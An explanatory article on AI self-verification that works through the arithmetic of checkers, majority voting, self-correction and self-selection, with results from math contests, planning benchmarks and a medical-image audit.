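# When AI models fail to verify their own answers: visual perception and long multi-step reasoning

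## What is a self-check, and when can it improve an answer?

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, and its wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones. Users therefore often ask a model to check its work, or to answer the same question several times and keep the best or most common answer. Self-verification, or a self-check, is a model's judgment, made without outside evidence, of whether its own answer is correct. An external check is a test whose result does not come from the model's own judgment, such as running code the model wrote or passing its proof to a formal proof checker. A formal proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules.

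Much of the research concerns vision-language models and reasoning models. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text, so a user can show it a photograph of a shelf and ask how many bottles are on it. A reasoning model, which some papers call a "thinking model", is trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Many current systems are both.

### Four forms of self-checking

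Reflection is the checking or reconsidering that a model writes in its chain of reasoning before the final answer, typically with phrases like "wait" or "let me check". Reasoning models do this without being asked. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched model outputs for such phrases and found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% from the DeepSeek family, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. A keyword search can't establish whether the models actually checked anything.

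In a separate verification pass, the user or a program gives the question and the finished answer back to the same model and asks whether the answer is correct. If the model rejects the answer, the system may discard it, generate a new one, or ask the model to revise it. The effect on accuracy is calculated quite differently for each of these policies.

Self-selection and majority voting both start from several answers to one question. Models choose each fragment of text partly at random (a setting called temperature controls how much), so repeated runs can produce different answers. In self-selection, the same model then reads the candidates and picks one. In majority voting, also called self-consistency, a program counts the final answers and keeps the most common one. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (2025) describes voting for vision-language models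 alongside best-of-N, a relative of self-selection that keeps the candidate scored highest by a separate model, called a reward model. Of these methods, only voting relies on agreement between runs instead of a judgment of the answers.

When a system samples k answers to each problem, coverage, also called pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of those answers is correct. Selection loss is the gap between coverage and the accuracy of the answers the system chooses. That accuracy cannot exceed coverage, because choosing among the samples cannot produce a correct answer that none of them contains.

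### Why checking looked easier than solving

Finding the roots of x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 0 takes a method and some luck with factoring, but checking whether 3 is a root takes only one substitution. Substituting 3 gives 27 − 54 + 33 − 6 = 0, so 3 is a root. A solver that often fails to find the roots could still be reliable at checking them, and could then reject its own wrong answers.

*The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the expectation that checking an answer is easier than producing one to two older ideas. Psychologists distinguish recall from recognition, because a person who cannot produce a name may still know it on hearing it. Computer scientists distinguish finding a solution from checking one, and the open question of P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most suspect that it cannot. Language models need not follow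 either pattern. *The Future of Facts* cites an earlier evaluation that found no gap between generating and verifying when the model Qwen-2 answered factual questions, but does not accept this as proof that facts lack such a gap.

Suppose a vision-language model reports 14 birds in a photograph. A checker may have to count the birds again, using the same visual perception that produced the first count, because there is no equation into which the answer can be substituted. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) states more generally that where a question has exactly one correct answer, anyone who can solve it can also verify a proposed answer by solving it and comparing the answers. Verification is then never harder than solving, but it may be no easier.

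When a problem has many correct answers, producing one can be easier than checking one. The same paper gives an example from graph theory, the mathematics of networks of points and links. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. It is easy to produce a pair that is not isomorphic, such as one graph with three links and another with four. Deciding whether an arbitrary pair is isomorphic can be hard, and mathematicians know of no method that is fast for every pair. So how much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one depends on the task, and checking has no advantage if it requires redoing the work.

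### The accuracy of accepted answers

How much a check helps depends on three numbers. The solver's accuracy, p, is the share of its answers that are right. The true acceptance rate, T, is the share of right answers that the checker marks as correct. The false acceptance rate, F, is the share of wrong answers that the checker marks as correct.

Out of all the solver's answers, a fraction pT is right and passes the check, and a fraction (1 − p)F is wrong and passes. Everything else drops out. The accuracy of the accepted answers is therefore

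pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and a checker accepts 90% of right answers. If the checker also accepts 70% of wrong answers, then 54% of all answers are right and accepted, and 28% are wrong and accepted, so about 66% of accepted answers are right (0.54/0.82). If it accepts only 20% of wrong answers, the share that are wrong and accepted falls to 8%, and about 87% of accepted answers are right. Lu and colleagues named the improvement over the solver alone "verifier gain". It is about 6 percentage points for the first checker and 27 for the second, though both accept 90% of right answers.

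The table adds two more checkers for the same solver.

| True acceptance (T) | False acceptance (F) | Share of answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 90% | 60% |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 82% | 66% |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 62% | 87% |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 31% | 87% |

The checker in the bottom row rejects more than half of the right answers, yet 87% of the answers it accepts are right. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a single-author preprint, proves the formula and gives a second form that explains why. This form expresses the solver's accuracy as odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 60% becomes odds of 1.5. A check multiplies these odds by T/F, so a ratio of 1, as in the top row, leaves accuracy unchanged. The ratio is 4.5 in both of the last two rows, so both lead to odds of 6.75, or 87%. The lower T in the bottom row means that more draws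 are needed. If every problem has the same 60% chance, a system that redraws after each rejection needs about 1.6 draws per accepted answer with the third checker and 3.2 with the fourth.

A checker's verdicts can be mostly correct without improving the answers. For example, if the solver is 95% accurate, a checker that approves every answer is correct 95% of the time, but its gain is zero.

In Aksu's model, repeating a lenient check can make up for its leniency if the verdicts are independent of each other, given whether the answer is right. Five independent checks with T = 0.9 and F = 0.7 multiply the odds by about 3.5, and answers that pass all five are right 84% of the time, still a little short of one strict check. The five checks also reject about 41% of the right answers. But five passes by one model over the same answer are rarely independent. A model that missed an error because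 the sentence around it was persuasive is likely to miss it again for the same reason. In Aksu's model, a check that re-reads the same evidence as an earlier one multiplies the odds by a ratio close to 1, so it barely changes them.

T and F also describe the recount of the birds. Suppose the checker counts again and accepts the first count if the two match. T is then the chance that the second count is right, and F is the chance that it repeats the first count's mistake. Suppose also that each count is right 60% of the time. If wrong counts are spread evenly over four numbers, F is 0.1 and 90% of accepted counts are right. If wrong counts always land on the same number, perhaps because a branch half hides one bird, F is 0.4 and 69% of accepted counts are right. The percentage is lower because the checker repeats mistakes more often, even though it counts just as accurately.

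This is also why F has to come from the solver's own wrong answers. A checker may be much better at catching other solvers' mistakes than the ones it would make itself.

### Where resampling stops

The formula describes a single pass over a set of answers, in which rejected answers are discarded. A system that must answer every question has to replace them, usually by generating new answers until one passes the check. Lu and colleagues note that this repeated sampling approaches the single-pass accuracy of accepted answers only if the solver has some chance of producing a correct solution.

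Resampling with a self-check can't raise accuracy if the model has no chance of answering the remaining problems correctly. Suppose a model is always right on 60% of problems and always wrong on the other 40%, so its average accuracy is 60%, as before. With T = 0.9 and F = 0.2, the check rejects a wrong answer four times in five, so on the bad problems the system accepts a wrong answer after five draws on average. On the good problems it accepts a right answer, and the final accuracy is still 60%. Lowering F only increases the number of draws before a wrong answer is accepted. At F = 0, the system never accepts an answer to the bad problems, so it keeps drawing forever or gives up. Coverage stays at 60% for any number of samples.

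The check is still useful here if the system may decline to answer. It can check each answer once, discard the ones it rejects, and be right on 87% of the rest. This improves accuracy by withholding wrong answers rather than correcting them, and reported gains from self-checking sometimes mix the two.

Real models fall between the two extremes. Suppose each draw is right with probability 0.9 on half of the problems and 0.3 on the other half, which again averages 0.6. Resampling with the same strict checker (T = 0.9, F = 0.2) ends at about 98% on the easy half and 66% on the hard half, or 82% overall, compared with the 87% predicted by using the average p in the formula. For any checker with T above F, resampling ends at a lower accuracy when p varies across problems than when every problem has the same average p. A benchmark score alone is therefore not enough to predict how much resampling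 will help.

### Majority voting

The eighteenth-century Condorcet jury theorem is about groups that decide by majority vote. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its assumptions: there are exactly two options, every member votes for one of them, all members are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and they vote independently. Under these assumptions, if the number of members is odd, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows.

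If nine independent votes on a yes/no question are each right with probability 0.6, the majority is correct about 73% of the time. With twenty-five votes, it is correct about 85% of the time. But when each vote is right less than half the time, adding votes makes the majority less accurate. At a probability of 0.4, the majority of nine votes is correct only 27% of the time.

The 50% condition applies to each problem separately, so a model can score 60% on a benchmark without meeting it on every problem. If the model is always right on 60% of problems and always wrong on the rest, all nine votes on a problem repeat the same answer and accuracy stays at 60%. In the mixed case, the model has a 0.9 chance of answering correctly on half of a set of yes/no problems and a 0.3 chance on the other half. A nine-vote majority is then right on nearly all of the easy half but only 10% of the hard half.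 Voting therefore lowers overall accuracy from 60% to 55%, whereas a strict checker raised the same solver's accuracy to 82%.

Most questions in mathematics have many possible answers, so an answer can win the vote without a majority. On any one problem, the vote converges on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical survey, notes that the correct answer can win even when the model reaches it only 30% of the time, if the wrong answers are scattered. An arithmetic slip in one run and a misread quantity in another seldom lead to the same wrong number.

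Voting tends to fail when one wrong answer is more likely than the right one. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.3, one wrong answer has 0.4, and the rest is spread over other answers. Eight samples contain the right answer at least once with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, about 94%, but it gets more votes than the common wrong answer only 29% of the time. It gets fewer 55% of the time and ties otherwise. With a hundred samples it leads about 10% of the time, and with a thousand less than once in ten thousand. More sampling therefore raises coverage but moves the vote towards the wrong answer. The gap between coverage and the vote's accuracy is selection loss, which a good judge could in principle recover but counting votes cannot.

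In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Wang, Wei and colleagues applied voting to language models, on the assumption that correct lines of reasoning agree on their final answer more often than incorrect ones. They showed a model a few hand-written worked examples, drew 40 solutions to each question, and kept the most common final answer. They compared this with a single solution generated by always choosing the most probable next fragment of text. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%, and that of one version of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 60.1% to 78.0%. Voting required no additional training and no extra model, which largely explains why it became the standard point of comparison.

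Two of their smaller results fit the theory closely. When asked whether a coin was still heads up after four flips, the weakest model, UL2-20B, scored 50.4% without voting and 50.5% with it, where chance is 50%. It scored zero at joining the last letters of four words, both without voting and with forty votes.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the solution. With probabilities adjusted for length, PaLM-540B reached 74.1% on GSM8K, no better than plain counting. The model had given its right and wrong solutions nearly equal probabilities. The researchers concluded that it could not distinguish well between them, although voting still succeeded on these problems.

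Gains can be much smaller on harder problems. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, tested small open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Self-consistency raised accuracy from 74.2% to 80.8% on GSM8K, but only from 11.7% to 12.5% on problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition. They also separated out the cases where the majority is wrong and a minority answer is right, on which voting scores 0% by construction.

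### The effective number of votes

Errors that recur together across samples or models because they share a cause are correlated errors, and a simple formula measures what they cost. Score each vote 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and let v be the variance of one score, a measure of how widely it spreads around its average. Averaging N independent votes shrinks the variance to v/N, which is the whole reason why a crowd is steadier than one person. If every pair of votes has correlation r, the N variances come with N(N − 1) covariances of size rv each, and the variance of the average becomes v(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. Independent votes would reach this same variance with a crowd of size

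N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

The effective number of votes equals N, the actual number, when the correlation r is 0, and falls to one when r is 1. Between those values, it never exceeds 1/r. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes are therefore steadier than one but worth fewer than ten independent votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven developers. The models labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors, r, was 0.391, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more similar models could raise that only to about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for simulated independent voters with the same individual error patterns. All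 nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine gave the same label, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, because the correct label was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which they disagreed. The number also describes different models, whereas samples from one model have even more in common, since they share the same training, weights and prompt.

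Repeated samples from one model can be independent on any single problem, but they are correlated across problems because each problem is equally hard for all of them. Aksu defines this correlation, r, as the variance of accuracy across problems divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average accuracy. A model that is always right on some problems and always wrong on the rest has r = 1, so any number of its votes count as one. A model with accuracy 0.9 on half of the problems and 0.3 on the other half has r = 0.375, so nine of its votes count as 2.25 independent votes.

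The formula still overestimates the accuracy of voting in that last case. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the effective number to approximate the accuracy of a majority, treating the vote total as a bell curve. For the mixed solver this predicts about 62%, but the true figure, worked out above, is 55%. The approximation matches the variance of the total but misses that, on half of the problems, the average total favors the wrong answer. Aksu proves that as votes increase without limit, the share of problems the majority gets wrong approaches the share on which an individual vote is worse than a coin toss (setting aside any at exactly one half), which here is half of them. If individual votes were better than a coin toss on every problem, correlation would only slow the majority's approach to full accuracy.

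### Self-correction and the answer key

Voting and filtering do not change the text of an answer. In early 2023 several groups tried a more ambitious self-check, in which a model criticises its answer and then rewrites it. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses the same model to write a draft, give feedback on it and revise it, repeating up to four times. Results improved by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks. The large gains came in tasks such as writing dialogue, inventing acronyms and reversing the sentiment of a review.

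Mathematics was the exception, with scores barely changing: GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%, ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0%, and GPT-4 from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT responded that everything looked good in 94% of cases. About 25% of its first answers were wrong, so even if the other 6% of its feedback fell entirely on real errors, it approved roughly three in four wrong answers. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the gain rose above 5 points, so the model could correct some errors once something else had identified them.

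Other papers from the same months reported better results. In *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023) asked a GPT-3.5 model to find problems in its answer and then improve it, and they stopped the loop as soon as the answer matched the answer key. GSM8K accuracy rose from 77.95% to 85.43%. They disclosed their use of the answer key and added that performance decreased without it. *Reflexion* (2023) had a model turn a success-or-failure signal from its environment into written notes for the next attempt, and reported a 20% improvement on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

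Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested the same self-correction procedure with and without an answer key on GSM8K, HotpotQA and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again, for at most two rounds. With the key, the process stopped at the first correct answer, whereas without it the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

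On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 started at 75.9%. It reached 84.3% with the answer key, but without the key it fell to 75.1% after one round and 74.7% after two. GPT-4 rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with the key and fell to 89.0% without it. The largest drop was for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round without the key. With the key, its score rose to 89.7%, but random guessing could produce most of that rise. Each question has five options, so guessing at random among the options not yet rejected would raise the score from 75.8% to about 88% after two extra tries.

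Revision can lower accuracy because it breaks some right answers while fixing some wrong ones, and a model that is usually right has far more right answers to break. If p is the model's initial accuracy, revision raises accuracy only when the share of wrong answers it fixes is more than p/(1 − p) times the share of right answers it breaks. That factor is about 3 for GPT-3.5, at 75.9% accuracy, and about 21 for GPT-4, at 95.5%. With an answer key, right answers are never sent back for revision, so none are broken and any fix, even a lucky one, raises accuracy. On GSM8K, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three times in four, and that when it changed an answer, it more often broke a right one than fixed a wrong one.

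They also examined whether apparent improvement came from extra attempts or clearer instructions. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers. A debate that used nine responses reached 83.0% on GSM8K, while a plain vote over nine responses reached 88.2%. One Self-Refine task asked for sentences that use 20 to 30 given concepts, but the requirement to include all of them was made clear only in the feedback stage. When the first prompt included this requirement, the first draft covered 81.8% of the concepts, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

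The wording of the review request also matters, and it partly explains the largest drops. GPT-3.5 was tested with a prompt from Kim and colleagues that tells the model to find problems, which implies there are some. With a neutral request to verify the answer, GPT-4-Turbo fell only from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K, a difference of one question in a sample of 200. None of the prompts that Huang and colleagues tried improved on the first answer, though several of the stronger models' losses are too small to mean much. All the models they tested date from 2023, and none was a reasoning model of the kind that now includes checks in its first answer.

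## Does choosing among many sampled answers remove errors in mathematics?

Choosing among finished answers avoids the main danger of revision, which is turning right answers into wrong ones, but it can still fail in three ways. The samples may contain no correct answer. A correct answer may be among them but get fewer votes than a wrong one. Or a judge, often the same model, may pick a wrong answer over the correct one.

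Competition mathematics is convenient for measuring this because the answers are usually whole numbers, which a program can compare with an answer key without judging the reasoning.

### Eight attempts at fifty olympiad problems

The AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize 3 (AIMO 3) was a 2026 contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. Each entry was a program that had five hours on one graphics processor to answer 50 problems, some as hard as those of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Every answer was an integer from 0 to 99,999.

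*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes 42 submissions, most of them using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The program made eight attempts at each problem, with the same instructions but different random seeds. The model could write and run Python code during an attempt, so some of its calculations had an external check, but nothing outside the model checked the final answers. Once four attempts agreed, the program cancelled the rest. It then took a vote that gave more weight to attempts in which the model had been more confident of its own text.

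Over 21 runs with identical settings, scores averaged 39.3 out of 50 and ranged from 34 to 42. Nitarach then tried to make the errors less alike by giving the attempts different instructions. One instruction was to start with small cases, another was to work backwards from the conditions on the answer, and a third was to classify the problem and recall standard techniques.

| Instructions for the eight attempts | Score out of 50 |
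|---|---|
| Original prompt (21 runs) | 39.3 on average |
| Five original, one of each alternative | 40 |
| Three original, five alternative | 40 |
| Two of each prompt | 38 |
| All "small cases" | 37 |
| All "work backwards" | 39 |
| All "classify" | 36 |
| All "write code first" (3 runs) | 41, 38, 34 |
| Original prompt, lower temperature (0.5) | 38 |
| Two of each prompt, lower temperature (0.5) | 36 |

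These numbers are not enough to support Nitarach's conclusion that more diversity makes the score worse. Most settings were run only once, and scores from identical runs had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so a score of 38 or 40 could easily differ from 39.3 by chance. The code-first prompt looked like an improvement until Nitarach ran it twice more. The table does make a large gain from varied prompts unlikely.

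The choice of model mattered far more. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, also with eight attempts, averaged 31.0 over three runs. With 32 attempts it scored 26, because the attempts shared the same five hours, so each had less time.

### An estimate of correlation that ignores the votes

To explain why varied prompts did not help, Nitarach argues that the errors were already uncorrelated, so there was nothing left for the prompts to fix. The evidence is an estimate of the correlation between attempts, calculated separately for each problem. If v of N attempts are right and p = v/N, the estimate is

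r = [v(v − 1) / (N(N − 1)) − p²] / [p(1 − p)].

The first term in the numerator is the chance that two different attempts, picked at random from the N, are both right. The second, p², is what that chance would be if the attempts were independent. This looks reasonable, but p comes from the same votes as the first term. Replacing v with Np turns the first term into p(Np − 1)/(N − 1), and the numerator becomes

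p[(Np − 1) − (N − 1)p] / (N − 1) = −p(1 − p) / (N − 1).

Dividing by p(1 − p) leaves

r = −1/(N − 1).

The estimate does not depend on the number of right answers. With eight attempts, it is −0.143 whether one or seven were right. If all or none of the attempts at a problem were right, the denominator is zero and the estimate is undefined.

Nitarach calculated 19 correlation estimates across four models, and all were negative. The values are −0.500 for three attempts, −0.250 for five, and −0.167, −0.143, −0.100 and −0.067 for 7, 8, 11 and 16. They all match −1/(N − 1), where N is the number of attempts. Nitarach noticed that −0.500 is the lowest possible value for three attempts and set those results aside as showing only the sign of the correlation, but the sign is as automatic as the size.

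The formula is therefore not evidence that the errors were independent. It also cannot support Nitarach's explanation that wrong answers were scattered over many values, because v counts only right answers. The formula would give the same result if every wrong attempt had produced the same number.

In the repeated runs, the vote seems to have failed on many of the same problems each time, as it would if the errors on them recurred. Assuming that all 50 problems were equally hard, Nitarach estimated that a single attempt was right 69% of the time. Under that assumption, the vote would be right on any given problem about 79% of the time, and scores would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 2.9. The actual standard deviation was 1.7, which is roughly what one would see if the program always solved 33 of the problems, never solved five, and had an even chance of solving each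 of the other twelve.

### How many points did the vote lose?

The contest organisers estimated gpt-oss-120b's coverage with twenty samples (pass@20) at about 45.5 out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval of 43 to 48. Nitarach writes that "six points" separate this estimate from the best vote, and calls the difference selection loss. But the best run scored 42, which is 3.5 points below the estimate. A gap of about six points matches the average run, which scored 39.3.

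The average run is the better comparison because the best of 21 runs partly reflects luck. But selection loss does not explain all of the 6.2 points. The vote chose from at most eight attempts, and eight samples contain a right answer less often than twenty do. Coverage kept rising with more samples, to about 49 problems with a hundred. The organisers' estimate is also for the private set of problems, which Kaggle normally keeps for the final ranking, while daily submissions are normally scored on a public set. Nitarach attributes the gap to right answers that were outvoted within the pool of eight, but does not count the problems on which this happened.

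Nakago (2026), another competitor, took a similar view of the contest in the talk *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify*. Nakago put an open model's pass@20 at 47, the score needed for the grand prize, and pointed out that no entry reached that score. Nakago classes these problems as hard to verify, unlike factoring an integer, where an answer can be checked by multiplying the proposed factors.

Nakago also described the luckiest way for an entry to divide its five hours among the problems. It would give medium problems enough time for a majority answer to form, but stop early on the hardest ones and rely on a right answer having turned up in the first few samples. This makes sense if the most common answer to a hard problem is wrong.

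### Wrong answers that win repeatedly

*Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) gives several examples from the AIME, an American competition whose answers are integers below 1,000. For a 2025 problem about a sawtooth function, two of 16 samples had the correct answer, 259, but the vote selected 23. For a 2026 problem about sums of binomial coefficients, two of 16 samples again had the correct answer, 39, but the vote selected 0 in two runs and 501 in another. The paper presents these as examples of failure, so they don't show how often it occurs.

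In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted such losses over a whole planning benchmark. They asked models to plan responses to disasters using 26 software tools, for tasks such as mapping floods or assessing damaged buildings. A plan states which tools to run, with what inputs, and which results to pass to later steps. As in a long calculation, a wrong choice at one step can cause errors in every step that depends on it. A program compared each plan with a reference that experts had validated, on 183 tasks. The models wrote 32 or 34 plans per task, and a vote kept the most common one.

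With plain repeated sampling, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini produced at least one correct plan on 139 tasks, and the vote chose a correct plan on 121 of them. The vote chose a wrong plan on the other 18, and a further 44 tasks had no correct plan to choose. In the first run of the open model Qwen3.5-9B, the vote caused more of the failures. It missed an available correct plan on 30 tasks, two of them because of ties, while 24 tasks had no correct plan. The number of tasks with at least one correct plan rose from 107 with one plan to 159 with the full set, but the vote chose correctly on only 124 to 129 tasks from four plans onwards.

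Some of these losses could have been differences in notation, since the program accepted only exact matches. Chen and colleagues examined 60 of them. A language model labeled the errors, and three people reviewed the labels. In 57 cases, the winning plan used a wrong tool or passed the wrong information between steps. The other three differed only in the order of independent steps.

They also checked whether the same wrong plan kept winning. Their second method of generating plans was nominally a tree search, but the version they ran drew complete plans separately, as plain sampling does, using a different prompt. With Qwen3.5-9B, both methods produced a correct plan on 15 tasks but gave more votes to a wrong one. The same wrong plan won under both methods on 14 of those tasks. When they compared two separate runs of plain sampling, this happened in both runs on 25 tasks, and the same wrong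 plan won on 24. Getting the same winner from a repeated vote was therefore not evidence that the plan was correct on these tasks.

GPT-4o-mini's errors depended more on the prompt. Of the 22 tasks on which the second method outvoted a correct plan, plain sampling chose the same wrong plan on only five. This is not directly comparable with 14 of 15, because the 22 tasks include some on which plain sampling did not outvote a correct plan. Counted the same way, the figure for Qwen3.5-9B would be between a half and two-thirds, which is still much higher.

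On one task, 25 of GPT-4o-mini's 32 votes with the plain-sampling prompt went to a plan that wrongly made one step wait for the result of another. With the second method, that plan got only two votes. Across all the tasks where GPT-4o-mini's vote chose a wrong plan, that plan's average share of the votes fell from 68% to 41% with the second method. The number of correct choices rose from 121 to 131. So a new prompt can sometimes make a recurring error less common, although none of the new prompts in the AIMO 3 experiments had a clear effect.

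Chen and colleagues then gave a language model the tool specifications and asked it to choose among the three plans with the most votes. They pooled the results from nine sets of plans, so the same task can appear more than once. In 181 cases, the plan with the most votes was wrong but a correct plan was among the top three. The model chose a correct plan in 90 of these cases, compared with about 66 expected from random choice, and a wrong plan in the other 91.

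The judge also overturned 175 correct answers chosen by the vote, so using it on every problem would have lowered accuracy. As with revision, most answers were already right, so the judge had more chances to introduce errors than to fix them. Letting the judge intervene only when the vote was close removed most of the harm but produced no reliable gain.

### Letting the model choose its own answer

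In Jain's workshop paper *The Self-Verification Cliff*, the model that solved each problem also judged the candidate answers. The test used 86 AIME problems, with eight samples for each. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini had at least one correct sample on 54.7% of the problems (47) but chose a correct one on only 41.9% (36). Of its 50 failures, 39 had no correct sample, so even a perfect judge could have chosen a correct answer in only the other 11.

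Jain also reports that self-selection recovered 36% of the headroom, meaning the distance between the accuracy of a single answer and coverage. If s is the single-answer accuracy, then

(41.9 − s) / (54.7 − s) = 0.36,

which gives s ≈ 34.7%. Self-selection therefore raised accuracy by about 7 points. Perfect selection would have raised it by about 20, so nearly two-thirds of the possible gain went unused. For Google's Gemini-3.5-flash, the recovered share was 43%. Majority voting did not close the gap either.

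When a stronger model from another developer chose among the answers, accuracy was 3.5 points higher than when the model chose for itself. When a weaker outside model chose, accuracy was 2.3 points lower. Jain concludes that an outside checker helps only if it is at least as capable as the solver. That is plausible, but on 86 problems these differences are a net gain of three problems and a net loss of two, which could be due to chance.

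Jain also claims that the gap widens as models become better at solving, based on only one comparison between two models, in which the stronger solver had the larger gap. The paper calls the gap "a structural ceiling" on improvement by a single model, but the gap may shrink with a different way of judging or with more computation.

### Does more computation spent on judging help?

Choosing among many sampled answers helps at first, according to a larger set of experiments in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had two models, Qwen3.5-4B and gpt-oss-20b, each generate 128 solutions per problem and score their own solutions repeatedly from 1 to 10. For each problem, they kept the solution with the highest average score. The problems came from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), the programming benchmark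 LiveCodeBench, and a set of reasoning puzzles.

To see what repetition changes, take one right and one wrong solution to the same problem. Let q be the chance that the judge's final scores put the wrong solution level with the right one or above it. The ranking error is the average of q over all such pairs, and it splits into two parts:

q = q² + q(1 − q).

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance. If the judge is equally likely to order the pair either way, each part is 0.25. If it always puts the wrong solution first, the variance is 0 and the squared bias is 1, so a judge with low variance is consistent but may still be wrong.

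Averaging more scores brings each solution's result closer to the judge's long-run average score for that solution. Repetition therefore pushes q towards 0 and removes the error only if the judge scores the right solution higher on average. If it scores the wrong one higher, q moves towards 1 and the judge settles on the wrong answer.

Buvanesh and colleagues developed a scoring method that presents solutions in random groups of four. Between 10 and 20 rounds of judging, the variance fell by 19–28%, while the squared bias changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias already made up 66–87% of the ranking error. By extrapolating the fall in variance and assuming constant bias, they estimated that bias would eventually account for 91–99% of the error. The accuracy of the chosen answers levelled off an average of 14.3 percentage points below coverage.

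One HMMT problem shows how such a bias can arise. It gives three equations for positive numbers x, y and z:

x^(log₂(yz)) = 2⁸·3⁴, y^(log₂(zx)) = 2⁹·3⁶, z^(log₂(xy)) = 2⁵·3¹⁰,

and asks for the smallest possible value of xyz. Let a, b and c be the base-2 logarithms of x, y and z. Taking logarithms of the equations fixes the values of a(b + c), b(c + a) and c(a + b). Changing the signs of a, b and c together leaves all three unchanged, so every solution has a partner in which x, y and z become their reciprocals. The two possible values of xyz are 576 and 1/576, and the correct answer is 1/576.

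Of gpt-oss-20b's 128 solutions, 45 gave the correct answer and 67 gave 576, so the vote chose 576. The wrong solutions assumed that x, y and z were greater than 1, although the problem says only that they are positive. When the model judged one of these wrong solutions alone, it scored it 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 evaluations. Another evaluation would have added almost nothing, because the algebra was sound and the model kept accepting the assumption. When the model judged solutions in groups of four, its average score for the same solution was 2.6, so how it judged mattered far more here than how many times it did so.

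Extra judging can also help before the solutions are complete. When Buvanesh and colleagues used the scores to abandon unpromising attempts partway through, three rounds of scoring instead of one raised final accuracy by 2–6 points. Adding candidates helped less. With an earlier method that compares solutions in pairs, going from 8 to 128 candidates on HMMT raised accuracy modestly, but coverage grew faster, and the gap between them widened from about 6 points to 11.

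A larger model, Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro, had the same problem on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of practical command-line tasks. It made eight attempts at each task and judged summaries of them. Its accuracy levelled off about 9 points below coverage. As with the smaller models, the bias stopped falling while the variance continued to shrink.

Using a different judge reduced some of the bias that remained after repeated scoring. After 20 rounds of scoring its own HMMT solutions, Qwen3.5-4B chose a correct one on 67.6% of problems. Having the more capable gpt-oss-20b score the same solutions raised this to 75.0%, and the same change raised the result on LiveCodeBench from 57.0% to 71.6%. These gains support Jain's result for the stronger checker, and the difference is clearer here. But someone with access to the stronger model could also have it solve the problems itself, and the experiment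 doesn't show that using it as a judge is better.

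## Can a model tell that it has misread an image?

A judge of a mathematical solution can at least follow the algebra, but checking an answer about a picture usually means looking at the picture again, as with the recounted birds. Looking again helps only if the model doesn't repeat its mistake.

### An audit on medical images

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model can tell that it has misread an image, using an audit they call VeriMap. They tested six open vision-language models, three general and three specialised in medicine. The models are small by current standards, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The questions came from five medical datasets and asked, for example, which organ an image shows, which side a finding is on, or how many findings there are.

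Each model first answered a question about an image. The researchers then started a new conversation with no record of the first, gave the same model the image, the question and the proposed answer, unchanged, and asked whether the answer was correct. The model never saw the reference answer. Afterwards, a separate language model labeled each answer by comparing it with the reference, and a human expert agreed with 98 of 100 sampled labels.

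Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the models accepted an average of 71.0% of their wrong answers. Of all verdicts, 48.5% were mistaken. In 27 of the 30 combinations, the share of wrong answers the model accepted was higher than the share of right answers it rejected.

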